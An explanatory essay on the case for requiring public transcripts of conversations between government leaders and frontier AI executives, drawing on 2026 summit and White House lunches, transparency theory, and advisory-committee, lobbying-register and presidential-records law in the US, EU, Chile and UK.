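# Mandatory Public Disclosure of Conversations Among People With Power Over AI

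## Private talks about AI and the case for publishing them

A law on conversation disclosure for artificial intelligence (AI) would require the people who steer the technology to publish transcripts or recordings of what they say to each other about it. It would mainly cover heads of state and government, senior officials, and executives of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. A notice that two people met would not count as disclosure. The idea borrows from institutions that already open some of their deliberations, such as central banks and public boards under open-meeting laws. It faces familiar objections from diplomacy, national security and business. Disclosure matters for AI because a few governments and a few firms now shape a good deal of AI policy in private.

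### The lunch at Évian

On 17 June 2026 the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large industrialised democracies, had a working lunch with about a dozen technology executives at Évian-les-Bains in France. According to Kirton (2026) in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, this was the second formal session with company representatives at a summit in the group's 52 years. The first was with internet executives in 2011.

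The public knew the guests and the topic beforehand. The French presidential office released the guest list (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit*, 2026), and the official theme was the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI (Chan, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang of Meta attended, as did the heads of smaller companies such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. President Donald Trump brought his secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce.

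Reporters could not sit in on the talk, so they learned about it from people who had their own reasons for sharing it. OpenAI was the most forthcoming. Axios's *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, briefed reporters afterwards and described "a coalescing" of countries and companies around a US-led forum for AI safety standards. The other companies did not immediately answer Axios's questions. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) cites an unnamed OpenAI official who said that Altman was the first chief executive to speak and that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, likened the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created after the financial crisis and which Carney once chaired.

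Two people with knowledge of the discussions gave CNBC another version, in which Amodei and Hassabis had called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. One of them said Amodei wanted cooperation on access to frontier models and a chip trade that excluded China. Anthropic declined to comment. Finally, a reporter for Axios' *New global order* confirmed some of the executives' words, including what Altman told the leaders: "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

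These accounts are compatible, but they leave citizens of the G7 countries knowing more about what the executives said in the room than about what their own leaders said. OpenAI's account centres on Altman's forum, while the account from CNBC's sources centres on Amodei and Hassabis. None of the reports quotes a head of government speaking in the meeting. Carney's views reached the public through an OpenAI official and unnamed sources, and his office did not immediately respond to CNBC. Trump told a press conference that the meeting was "excellent" and that AI is "both great and could be bad".

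Five days before the lunch, the US government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company had taken both offline worldwide. The Next Web noted that the company's talks with the Commerce Department were still going on that Monday. Amodei was therefore urging American leadership of international AI policy with the commerce secretary at the table. That may have had no effect on what he said, but nobody outside the room can tell without a full record of his remarks.

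### The lunch at the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump gave a lunch for technology executives at the White House. Shortly beforehand the White House had still not confirmed it, and AP's *AI Bosses Head to White House as Safety Pressure Builds* (2026) relied on CNN for the guests' names. Axios then obtained a list of 31 guests, and Trump posted a seating chart online.

The published accounts disagree about who attended the lunch. Stanciuc (2026), in *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI*, reported that OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, and that Altman did not attend. Barmann (2026), in *AI Leaders Powwow With Trump at White House Lunch*, listed Altman among those present. The accounts also disagree about the date of a private dinner that Trump had with Amodei just before the lunch. ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026)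 put it on Sunday night, and Barmann put it on Monday. Stanciuc's and ABC's versions are probably right, since both paid closer attention to the guests and the timetable, but readers should not have to guess which account is correct.

The lunch produced a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for internal controls on models, independent audits and a board-level committee to review each company's progress. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism attached to it. Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and told reporters that self-regulation was very important.

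What is known about how the document came about comes from leaks. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a private conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. A single unnamed source told Gold that Zuckerberg had started thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before. Politico reported that Zuckerberg drafted the text and that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped win over the AI companies.

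The most revealing exchange also came from unnamed people, who described it to *The Wall Street Journal*. Just after the executives had agreed to sign, Huang and others questioned Amodei about Anthropic's public warnings on AI, and Amodei replied that it was important to be honest. Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*, repeated the account but noted that The Next Web had not independently verified it. After the exchange, the group went outside and stood around the president. Huang told reporters that the developers were "moving together as one". Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, told CNBC there was "a lot of optimism and a sense of responsibility" in the room. If the *Journal*'s sources are right, the executives presented a united front in public without mentioning their dispute about how much the industry should tell the public about danger.

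Governments can do better than this without publishing anyone's words. When the British prime minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, Downing Street published a joint statement the same day. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) names the participants and the subjects, which ranged from disinformation to "existential threats". It also describes what the companies agreed to do, including working with a new government taskforce that had £100 million in start-up funding. It shows no sign of disagreement. It gives several paragraphs to Sunak's views and mostly reports the executives as agreeing. A reader cannot learn which of the three raised existential threats, or whether anybody asked for something in return.

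### A ladder of disclosure

The table describes five forms of openness between silence and a live broadcast, with the White House lunch as the test case.

| Form | What the public gets | What it would have added on the lunch of 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting register | Who met whom, when and on what subject | Whether Altman came, and when Amodei dined with Trump |
| Readout | A short official summary that one of the parties writes | An official account of the pledge and the reasons for it |
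| Minutes | A fuller summary of the points people raised and what they decided, usually edited | That some guests objected to public warnings, perhaps without their names |
| Delayed transcript | Every word, after a fixed time | Huang's questions and Amodei's answer, long after the pledge |
| Live recording | Every word, as people speak | The same exchange, on the day of the pledge |

Only the last two count as conversation disclosure. The US Federal Reserve is the best-known user of delayed transcripts. It releases transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years.

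In *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*, de Fine Licht and Naurin (2010) warn against treating levels of openness, such as those in the table, as equal steps that a legislator can move up one at a time. They treat openness as an ordinal scale, on which the steps have an order but the distance between them is not constant, and each step may change behaviour in its own way. For instance, ministers have different things to worry about when their votes are published than when their debates are broadcast.

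The two political scientists also distinguish disclosures by who controls the release, a distinction that applies at every level of the ladder. A government that must publish can still polish what it shows, or move the real discussion somewhere the rule does not cover (displacement). When the European Union put television cameras into meetings of its Council of Ministers, the commissioner Margot Wallström remarked that "we are gaining weight", because ministers had begun to hold long private lunches first. Information released by a third party, such as a journalist or a whistleblower, gives officials no time to prepare. In research that de Fine Licht and Naurin cite, press freedom worked better against corruption than disclosure rules that officials carried out themselves. Most of what the public knows about the two AI lunches came from leaks, which are hard for insiders to manage but are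 also patchy and favour whoever is willing to talk.

### Process, rationale and the choice of reader

The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two kinds of transparency that people often confuse when they call for it. Transparency of rationale means publishing a decision along with the facts and reasons behind it. Transparency of process means opening the deliberation itself. De Fine Licht and Naurin illustrate the difference with the Swedish parliament, where parties settle most votes in closed negotiations and then give citizens their reasons in an open debate.

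By this measure, the public saw some of the rationale behind the White House lunch and almost none of the process. Trump and the executives announced the pledge and defended self-regulation in front of cameras. The argument with Amodei was part of the process, as was whatever the companies traded to reach a common text. Mansbridge might accept this. LegBranch's *Is Too Much Transparency Crippling Congressional Deal-Making?* (2016) reports Mansbridge's position that the public deserves the rationale but not necessarily the process, since negotiators with no privacy are less free to explore their options. But Mansbridge was writing about legislators, whom voters can remove, unlike company executives.

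An advocate of conversation disclosure has to show why reasons given afterwards are not enough. De Fine Licht and Naurin answer that a sceptical citizen can dismiss such reasons as mere talk. An official who made a decision to please a company will still offer a public-spirited reason for it. Only the process would reveal whether that reason was the real one, provided that the record is honest and the participants did not make their deals elsewhere.

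A disclosure law must also specify who can read the record, and the right choice depends on what disclosure is for. The law could require publication to everybody, or it could give the full record to an auditor with the power to report wrongdoing and give the public only the auditor's conclusions. Some AI companies already let embedded assessors, outside evaluators with employee-like access, examine their technical work. An auditor can catch an official who lies about a meeting, but voters need to see the record to judge for themselves whether their president asked sensible questions about a dangerous technology.

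### The argument, premise by premise

The case for disclosing these conversations begins with how few people make the decisions. In one afternoon, six companies and one president decided, at least for now, that frontier developers in the United States would police themselves. Such decisions also affect people who can't vote there, such as Anthropic's foreign customers, whom the export controls cut off in June. Altman made the same point to the G7 leaders: "No single lab should be making the decisions." The main objection is that presidents and executives routinely make major decisions in private, and democracies hold them to account for the decisions, which everyone can see, without reading their conversations.

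Another argument for publication is that private talk conceals conflicts of interest and knowledge of risk. Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the commitments that Meta would then have to keep. Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips the industry runs on, reportedly rallied support for them and said in September that there should be no new AI laws. Duball relays a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models. Months later, the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, set off the autumn's alarm over safety. Critics can answer that outsiders may be able to infer most such conflicts from what each company sells, and that knowledge of risk is found more in test results and staff emails than in executives' private conversations. This is a serious difficulty for a narrow law, because a duty that covered only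 meetings between executives and officials would have missed the OpenAI emails. A duty broad enough to cover them would reach deep into a company's ordinary work.

The third premise is that exposure deters abuse. People who expect others to read their words should be slower to ask for or grant favours. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, says that open deliberation makes it harder for interest groups to capture government. The objection is that a disclosure rule may instead teach people to rehearse or to talk somewhere else.

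Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, questions the assumption behind all such monitoring. People who demand transparency usually presume that representatives want something different from what their constituents want, and that only the threat of punishment keeps them in line. Mansbridge argues that where voters can choose someone honest and competent who already shares their aims, it is more efficient to choose carefully and monitor less. In Mansbridge's view, this works best when future decisions are unpredictable, hard to monitor and in need of flexibility, which describes AI policy rather well. But shareholders and boards, not the public, select the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and they may be looking for other qualities. So the argument has some force for elected officials and little for company heads.

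The last argument for disclosure is that it would inform voters. A citizen who wants to know whether a leader understands the technology, or pressed the companies on safety, would learn more from an hour of transcript than from the remark that the meeting was excellent. Sceptics reply that few voters would read transcripts. That seems true but not very damaging, because journalists, legislators and rival companies would read them closely and report what they found. Sceptics also say that most voters would see the transcripts as excerpts chosen to make the speakers look bad, which is harder to answer.

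Someone could accept all of these arguments and still oppose full publication. A register would show who met whom, and an auditor might be enough to deal with officials who lie about what they agreed. Publishing transcripts is justified only if these weaker measures fail, and the strongest reason to think they do is that neither shows voters how their leaders reason. Bruno (2017) argues in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* that duties of transparency and permissions to act in private belong together, each with its own limits. On that view, the question for AI is where to draw the line between them.

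### Kokotajlo on building AGI in secret

The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* makes the most developed argument about secrecy at the top of the AI industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system at least as good as the best human specialists at every cognitive task.

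Kokotajlo expected that a company that built such a system would by default hide it for some months. He guessed that new capabilities at the time typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of them. The leaders of an AGI project would want to lengthen that gap because they would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder and someone shutting them down. A few dozen people inside the secret project would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected members of the US executive branch would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought the company would want the White House to know, because a president who knew the secret would see a whistleblower as a traitor.

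This set-up could lead to two bad outcomes. The group may convince itself that the system is safe when it is not, since hardly anyone can correct the group. Or the system may do what its makers want, which would give a few people unprecedented power over everyone else. Kokotajlo hoped that they would give the power away but pointed out that they would have reasons not to, such as fear of standing trial for earlier reckless decisions.

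Kokotajlo had once held the opposite view, that openness would intensify a race in which the least careful developer wins. He changed his mind after judging that the race was happening anyway and that China would learn of an American project whether or not the American public did. Similarly, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The case for openness depends heavily on this judgement. If secrecy did keep rivals from learning of a project for long, disclosure would do much more harm than Kokotajlo allows.

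This evidence strongly supports the premise that a few people decide for everyone, and gives good support to the half of the next premise about hidden knowledge of risk. It bears less on conflicts of interest in the ordinary commercial sense. Kokotajlo relies on a somewhat different mechanism from deterrence and informed voters. He argues that the main gain would come from putting ten to a thousand times more brainpower into the safety arguments, so that outsiders catch mistakes that insiders miss. Technical documents are more useful than transcripts for that purpose.

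Kokotajlo wanted the public to know what the latest systems can do and to be able to "observe & critique the decisionmakers", while keeping the models' weights, the files that would let anyone run them, away from terrorists. Kokotajlo recommended that companies publish scores for their best internal models, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to them, keep a public safety case up to date and let employees criticise it without prior approval. The recommendations don't include a duty to record or publish what the decision-makers say to each other. Kokotajlo conceded that the same tiny group would still make the decisions, though more people would take part in the discussion, and expressed no great confidence in the particular policies.

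That still seems to be the closest anyone has come to proposing disclosure of these conversations. The 2026 proposal for total research transparency would open nearly all frontier AI research to the public at once, but it covers research, not talks between executives and officials. No law or bill appears to require people at lunches like those in Évian and Washington to publish what they said, although a minor or local bill could easily have escaped notice.

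## Which people and which conversations would be covered

Every disclosure law must define which conversations it covers. Existing laws do this by the body that meets (such as an advisory committee), the office that one of the speakers holds (such as a minister's), or the subject discussed (usually an attempt to influence a public decision). A law that names bodies is simple to apply, but people can avoid it by never forming a committee. A law that names offices covers powerful people's conversations wherever they take place, even courtesy calls. A law that names subjects comes closest to covering what the public wants to know, but it relies on the speakers to admit that they were lobbying.

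Almost all of these laws produce minutes or a meeting register, not transcripts. A law requiring transcripts would still have to choose among the same triggers, and the older laws show where each one fails.

### When advisers become a committee

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers any committee, panel, task force or similar group that the president or an agency establishes or "utilizes" to obtain advice. It exempts groups made up entirely of federal officers and employees, so one outside member is enough to bring a group under the Act.

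A group covered by the Act must file a charter before it meets, and its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The government must announce each meeting in the Federal Register, its official gazette, normally 15 days ahead. The public may attend and submit statements. The committee must keep detailed minutes, certified by the chair, of who attended and what they discussed and concluded. Anyone may inspect the minutes, drafts and working papers, subject to the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. The committee does not have to make a transcript.

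An agency head can close a meeting on grounds taken from the Government in the Sunshine Act, the open-meeting law for federal boards. One ground is that the meeting would reveal trade secrets, and officials use it for other talks too. In April 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) gave notice of a series of meetings it had already held in private because it decided they were likely to reveal trade secrets. The meetings concerned a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry. Many conversations with frontier AI companies would qualify for closure on the same reasoning.

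Groups can also fall outside the Act. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover an American Bar Association committee that vetted possible judges for the Justice Department. The department used the committee's advice, but the Court decided that this did not count as "utilizing" the committee under the Act, because a literal reading would cover almost any organisation whose opinion a president sought. The Frontier Model Forum, an association that leading AI companies founded in 2023, could probably advise the White House privately for the same reason.

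The regulations under the Act exempt other kinds of meetings too. Officials may gather a group of people and ask each for an individual opinion, as long as they don't seek the group's collective advice. Committee members may meet privately to collect facts or draft papers. A subcommittee may also meet in private if it reports to its parent committee and the parent genuinely deliberates on the result. Each exception is sensible on its own, but together they allow a committee to do most of its thinking in private and then meet in public to approve a text.

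### The vice president's energy task force

The leading case on the limits of the Act arose from a group that President George W. Bush set up in January 2001 to write a national energy policy. Vice President Dick Cheney chaired it, and its formal members were all federal officials. Judicial Watch, a conservative watchdog, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued for its records. They alleged that energy executives and lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were effectively members, which would have disqualified the group from the exemption for all-federal groups.

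The argument had some support from a 1993 case about Hillary Clinton's health care task force, in which the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that an outsider might count as a member if the outsider's role was indistinguishable from a member's. The trial judge in the Cheney case therefore let the plaintiffs seek documents to find out who had done what. The government resisted, and in 2004 the Supreme Court sent the dispute back to the appeals court with instructions to take the burden on the executive branch more seriously.

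In 2005 the full appeals court ended the case with a much narrower test. It held that a committee remains wholly federal unless the president gives an outsider a vote or, if the group decides by consensus, a veto. Under this test, an executive can attend the meetings, argue at length and change the outcome without counting as a member. The judges chose this reading partly to avoid a constitutional conflict over the president's freedom to seek advice.

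The vote-or-veto test is easy to apply but very poor at detecting influence, since an executive who has persuaded the vice president doesn't need a vote. The public learned more about the energy task force in 2007, six years after its policy came out, when *The Washington Post* obtained a list of about 300 groups and individuals, many from the energy industry, who had met the task force's staff.

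The Trump administration's AI task force has the same structure. Its members are cabinet officials, other appointees and White House staff. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. It plans to "engage with frontier model developers". Under the Cheney test, its discussions can stay closed to the public even if those developers take part, as long as no developer gets a vote or veto.

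### The council of technology executives

The task force also ordered a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which does have outside members. It asked PCAST to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The Act should apply to PCAST, and the government has long accepted that it does.

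Trump re-established the council through Executive Order 14177 (White House, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026) in January 2025, but announced no members for 14 months. In February 2026, a group of Members of Congress (2026) complained to its co-chairs that there were no recent public records of its progress or membership. The White House named the first 13 members on 25 March in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026).

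PCAST's members include Zuckerberg, Huang, Su, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Almost all are current or former chief executives of major technology companies, according to *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026). The one university scientist is the physicist John Martinis. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served were university scientists and two were chief executives. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist* notes that Trump could still appoint 11 more people, so the balance may change. Courts have been reluctant to enforce the Federal Advisory Committee Act's balance requirement, though in 2020 a federal judge found that a commission on policing drawn entirely from law enforcement had violated it.

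The White House promised news of a first meeting when it announced the council's members, according to FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel*. The council was to advise the AI task force at a meeting on Friday 6 November, but the administration cancelled it. Sunil (2026) reported in *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs* that the Energy Department's website briefly listed 13 November as the new date, which the department then retracted by email. The White House did not explain the cancellation, according to 凤凰网's *科技股大跌次日，美国白宫突然取消顶级科技顾问会议* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. Rowe (2026), in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, mentions the Democrats' midterm victories as context, and Sunil mentions falling technology shares, but neither shows that these caused the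 cancellation.

The council does not seem to have met in public between its appointment and early December 2026. None of these reports mentions an earlier meeting, but this is weak evidence because a short online session might have attracted little attention. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027, which leaves the council little time to debate the report in public.

President Joe Biden's council worked differently. It livestreamed its meetings, and PCAST told visitors to its website to expect minutes about 45 days after each one. Members of the public could speak for two minutes each, up to ten minutes in all. For the meeting of 1 November 2024, the Department of Energy's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2024) gave notice under the Act and offered a livestream and seats in the room. However, the Department of Energy's *President’s Council of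 Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* announced a partly closed meeting for November 2022.

The minutes of 23 April 2024, when the council discussed a report on AI in scientific research, suggest what the current council could publish. PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* lists 28 members as participants, Su among them, and paraphrases the discussion speaker by speaker. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, warned that the country could lose its lead in AI through underinvestment and called it critical to fund a national pool of computing for researchers. A reader who knew that Nvidia sells the chips for such a pool could weigh his advice accordingly. The minutes also record a disagreement between the mathematician Terence Tao, who described AI's prediction of millions of new materials as a success, and the physicist Laura Greene,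 who later remarked that nobody in her field believed DeepMind's discoveries would help identify new materials.

That is more than anyone outside the room has officially learned about either of the 2026 lunches. But the minutes cover the presentation and approval of a report that a working group had already written. They mention that the group had spent much of its time on how to make models fairer, without recording that discussion. The current council's minutes would probably leave out similar discussions, because, according to Scientific American, subcommittees do most of the council's work and staff at a federally funded research centre largely prepare its reports.

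The Energy Department still holds open meetings for another committee. Its *Office of Science Advisory Committee* (2026) announced an open meeting in March, and the committee met again in July. The DOE Office of Science page for the July meeting links to an agenda, video and minutes. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind was one of the speakers on a plan for AI in science. Evidently the administration can put an executive from a frontier AI company on the public record when it chooses.

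Even if the council complied perfectly, the public would still not see most of its members' influence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests*, reports that at least one council member was on the guest list for the White House lunch in September, and Huang and Su were there too. The regulations define a committee meeting as a gathering that an agency approves so that members can deliberate on the matters they advise on, so three members having lunch with the president would not count as one.

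### Registers of ministers and lobbyists

The European Commission, the EU's executive, bases its disclosure duty on the office a person holds. Since late 2014, commissioners, their personal staff and the directors-general who head its departments have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists within two weeks. From 2025 the Commission extended the duty to all its managers and required minutes as well as a register entry. Officials may meet only lobbyists who have signed the EU's Transparency Register. The scheme's best feature is that this rule gives companies that want access their own reason to register.

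The 2014 rules defined a meeting as a bilateral encounter that one side had organised to discuss EU policy. They excluded spontaneous encounters and purely private or social ones. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors criticised the rules for covering too narrow a range of staff and contacts. The extension to managers addresses part of that criticism, but Commission officials still write the minutes, and a few lines can be enough to comply.

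The registers have still shown who gets meetings with officials. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations. People have had to request documents to learn what a company wanted. *Time* magazine did so in 2023 and obtained a seven-page paper in which OpenAI had argued to EU officials that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. Altman was publicly calling for regulation at the time. A register would have shown that OpenAI met the Commission, but not that what it told officials differed from what Altman was saying in public.

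Under Chile's 2014 lobbying law, whether a meeting must be disclosed depends on both the office the official holds and the subject discussed. Ministers, their deputies, heads of agencies, mayors, legislators and many others must record meetings in which someone promotes a private interest to influence their decisions. Each entry lists who attended, whom they represented, whether they were paid to lobby, and the meeting's place, date, length and specific subject. Officials also publish their travel and gifts. They can keep a meeting off the register if publication would harm national security or the general interest of the nation, but they must then report it confidentially to the comptroller general, the state's chief auditor. An AI law could copy this last provision with little change.

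The penalties are light, at most a few thousand US dollars for a knowing omission, and the president of the republic is not on the list. A worse weakness, exposed by a scandal in late 2023, is that coverage depends on what was discussed, so a minister can decide alone whether a conversation counts, with no record to check that judgement against. Several ministers had attended dinners with business leaders at the home of Pablo Zalaquett, a former mayor of Santiago who worked as a lobbyist, and had not registered them. The government maintained that the dinners were not lobbying, and perhaps some of them were not.

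The United States defines lobbying more narrowly and makes the lobbyist's side responsible for reporting it. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, an employee generally counts as a lobbyist only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying over a three-month period. A chief executive who occasionally calls the president will rarely reach that threshold. Companies report each quarter which issues they raised and which parts of government they contacted, but they do not list individual conversations.

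Every quarter, British government departments publish records of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, with a short statement of each meeting's purpose. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, an official advisory body, reported in 2021 that these records were often late, scattered and vague. Its report followed the Greensill affair, in which the former prime minister David Cameron had sent ministers and officials dozens of messages on behalf of a finance company. The records did not cover messages. Newer guidance also covers phone calls that appear in a minister's diary, and ministers who end up discussing official business at a social event should report anything significant to their department.

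The returns do record meetings with AI companies, including dinners that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had with Altman in March and April 2025. That August, *The Guardian* reported, citing two people with knowledge of the talks, that the two men had discussed a deal to give everyone in Britain the paid version of ChatGPT, at a cost of perhaps £2 billion. No deal followed, and ministers may well have been right to reject it. But the returns alone would not have told a reader that a company had raised a public contract of that size over dinner.

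### Two executives talking to each other

All of these laws apply only to conversations that include at least one public official. A call between the heads of two AI companies may matter just as much, for instance if they agree on what to tell the president about risk, but a state that tried to make them disclose what they said would meet much stronger legal resistance.

American courts have allowed governments to demand information about lobbying. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a federal lobbying law after interpreting it to cover only direct communication with Congress. Private association gets more protection. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Court stopped the state from obtaining the membership list of a civil rights organisation whose members faced reprisals. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down California's demand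 that charities give the state the names of their major donors. Such a demand must be substantially related to an important public interest and narrowly tailored to it. California had promised to keep the names confidential, so a duty to publish would be harder to defend.

Executives who discuss how to fight or support a bill are also engaging in political association. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that a California ballot campaign did not have to give its internal strategy messages to its opponents in a lawsuit. In 2024 the same court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because the requirement would compel them to speak on contested questions. A transcript of two chief executives discussing AI risk would also contain many opinions on contested questions.

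The state has more power over the business part of the conversation. *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) let the Federal Trade Commission demand reports from companies to check that they were obeying the law, and the Court remarked that corporations have a weaker claim to privacy than individuals. Antitrust agencies can obtain messages between competitors when they investigate. These powers let agencies collect records for a defined purpose, but they don't require companies to publish every call. No American court seems to have ruled on a law that required two private people to record and publish their conversations, but under these precedents a general duty to do so would probably be struck down. A duty to report any agreement between frontier AI companies on safety or access to models would be much more likely to survive.

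European law imposes a similar limit through the right to privacy. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence, and the European Court of Human Rights held in *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992) that private life can include professional life. A state may interfere with this right only by law, for a legitimate aim, and as far as is necessary in a democratic society. EU data protection rules apply a similar test to personal data, which includes a person's recorded words.

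The EU's Court of Justice has applied such tests strictly to publication. In 2010 it annulled rules that put the names of individual recipients of farm subsidies online, because the legislators had not properly considered less intrusive methods. The same year it let the Commission withhold the names of some people who had attended a meeting with beer industry representatives. In 2022 it struck down general public access to registers of company owners, reasoning that fighting money laundering was mainly a job for the authorities. Executives of frontier AI companies are public figures, which weakens their claim to privacy on matters of public interest. Even so, a European court would surely ask why the record had to be published when a regulator could read it instead.

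### Six conversations

A workable law would list positions in government and positions in frontier AI companies, and cover any conversation about AI policy between someone on one list and someone on the other. It would apply to calls, messages and dinners as well as formal meetings. It would also have to treat aides as speaking for the people they work for, or executives could avoid the law by having their staff make the call. Conversations among executives alone would need a separate, narrower disclosure duty.

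Presidents and prime ministers are the hardest officials to include, though some disclosure rules do cover them. Chile leaves its president out, and an American statute requiring the president to publish conversations would face the constitutional objections that shaped the Cheney decision. The British returns cover the prime minister, and the Commission's rules cover its president.

The table applies the existing triggers to six conversations. An entry under "office" or "subject" means disclosure of at most minutes or a line in a register, not a transcript.

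| Conversation | Body (US advisory committee law) | Office (Commission and UK rules) | Subject (Chile's lobbying law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit lunch with AI executives | No: the guests do not form an advisory committee | UK: yes, for the prime minister. Commission: doubtful, as its 2014 definition covers bilateral meetings | Yes for ministers whom a company tries to influence, but not for the president |
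| A CEO's call to a president | No: one person is not a group | Only where the rules cover both the head of government and telephone calls | No: the president is not on the list |
| Call between two CEOs | No | No: neither holds public office | No: nobody is lobbying an official |
| Company board meeting | No | No | No |
| Call between a CEO's aide and a president's aide | No | Commission: personal staff are on the list, but an unplanned call may escape. UK: generally no | Only if the official's aide is on the list |
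| Private dinner between a minister and a CEO | No | Commission: not if purely social. UK: the minister should report official business | Yes if the CEO lobbies, but the minister decides whether that happened |

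## Making and keeping the record

A disclosure law can only make public what someone has recorded and kept. If nobody took notes at the White House lunch in September, no law can now recover what Huang asked Amodei.

A conversation becomes a lasting record only if several conditions are met. Someone must have a duty to record it, and that duty must cover phone calls and messages as well as meetings. Someone must decide whether the conversation was official business. The speakers must not be able to delete the record without anyone noticing, and they must face consequences for losing it. American presidents, the European Commission and Wall Street banks have each failed to meet at least one of these conditions.

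### Nixon's tapes

The fullest known record of a president's private conversations comes from Richard Nixon's hidden taping system. In February 1971 the Secret Service hid microphones in the Oval Office for him, and it later added other rooms and telephones. The Oval Office recorders started when someone spoke, so Nixon never had to decide which conversations to record. By July 1973, when an aide, Alexander Butterfield, revealed the system to the Senate committee investigating the Watergate burglary and its cover-up, the Oval Office recorders had captured most of about 3,700 hours of tape. A year later the Supreme Court made Nixon surrender tapes to a prosecutor, and he resigned. Even so, one tape has a gap of eighteen and a half minutes that nobody has satisfactorily explained.

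Presidents had always owned their papers, and Nixon expected to keep his. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) describes the agreement he soon reached with the official in charge of government property. The tapes and more than 40 million pages would go to California in Nixon's custody, and the tapes could eventually be destroyed. Congress overrode the agreement by statute in 1974, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977). An appeals court later held that the papers had been Nixon's property when Congress took them, so in 2000 the government paid his estate $18 million.

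The Presidential Records Act of 1978 made the official records of later presidents public property from the start. It did not require them to tape their conversations, as Nixon had, and no later president is known to have run a comparable system. That is unsurprising, since the tapes helped force Nixon from office, but it means the Act protects a much less complete record than the one that inspired it.

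### The duties under the Presidential Records Act

The Presidential Records Act requires a president to ensure that the "activities, deliberations, decisions, and policies" of the office are adequately documented. "Deliberations" should cover many conversations, but the Act leaves the method to the president, and a memo written afterwards can be enough. The White House's published record of Trump's July 2019 call with the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, carried a warning on its first page that it was not a verbatim transcript and relied on the notes and recollections of staff. The Act does not specifically require even this kind of record for a president's call with a company's chief executive.

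Courts have been reluctant to make a president create a record. In 2019 *The Washington Post* reported that Trump had taken his interpreter's notes after a meeting with Vladimir Putin. Historians and watchdog groups sued over the missing records of his talks with foreign leaders. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2020, partly because courts generally cannot order a president to carry out official duties.

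In 2014, Congress required White House staff who send electronic messages about official business from a personal account to copy each message to an official account when they send it, or forward it there within 20 days. The rule relies on the sender to do this, and the sender may be the person with the most reason to keep the message out of the record.

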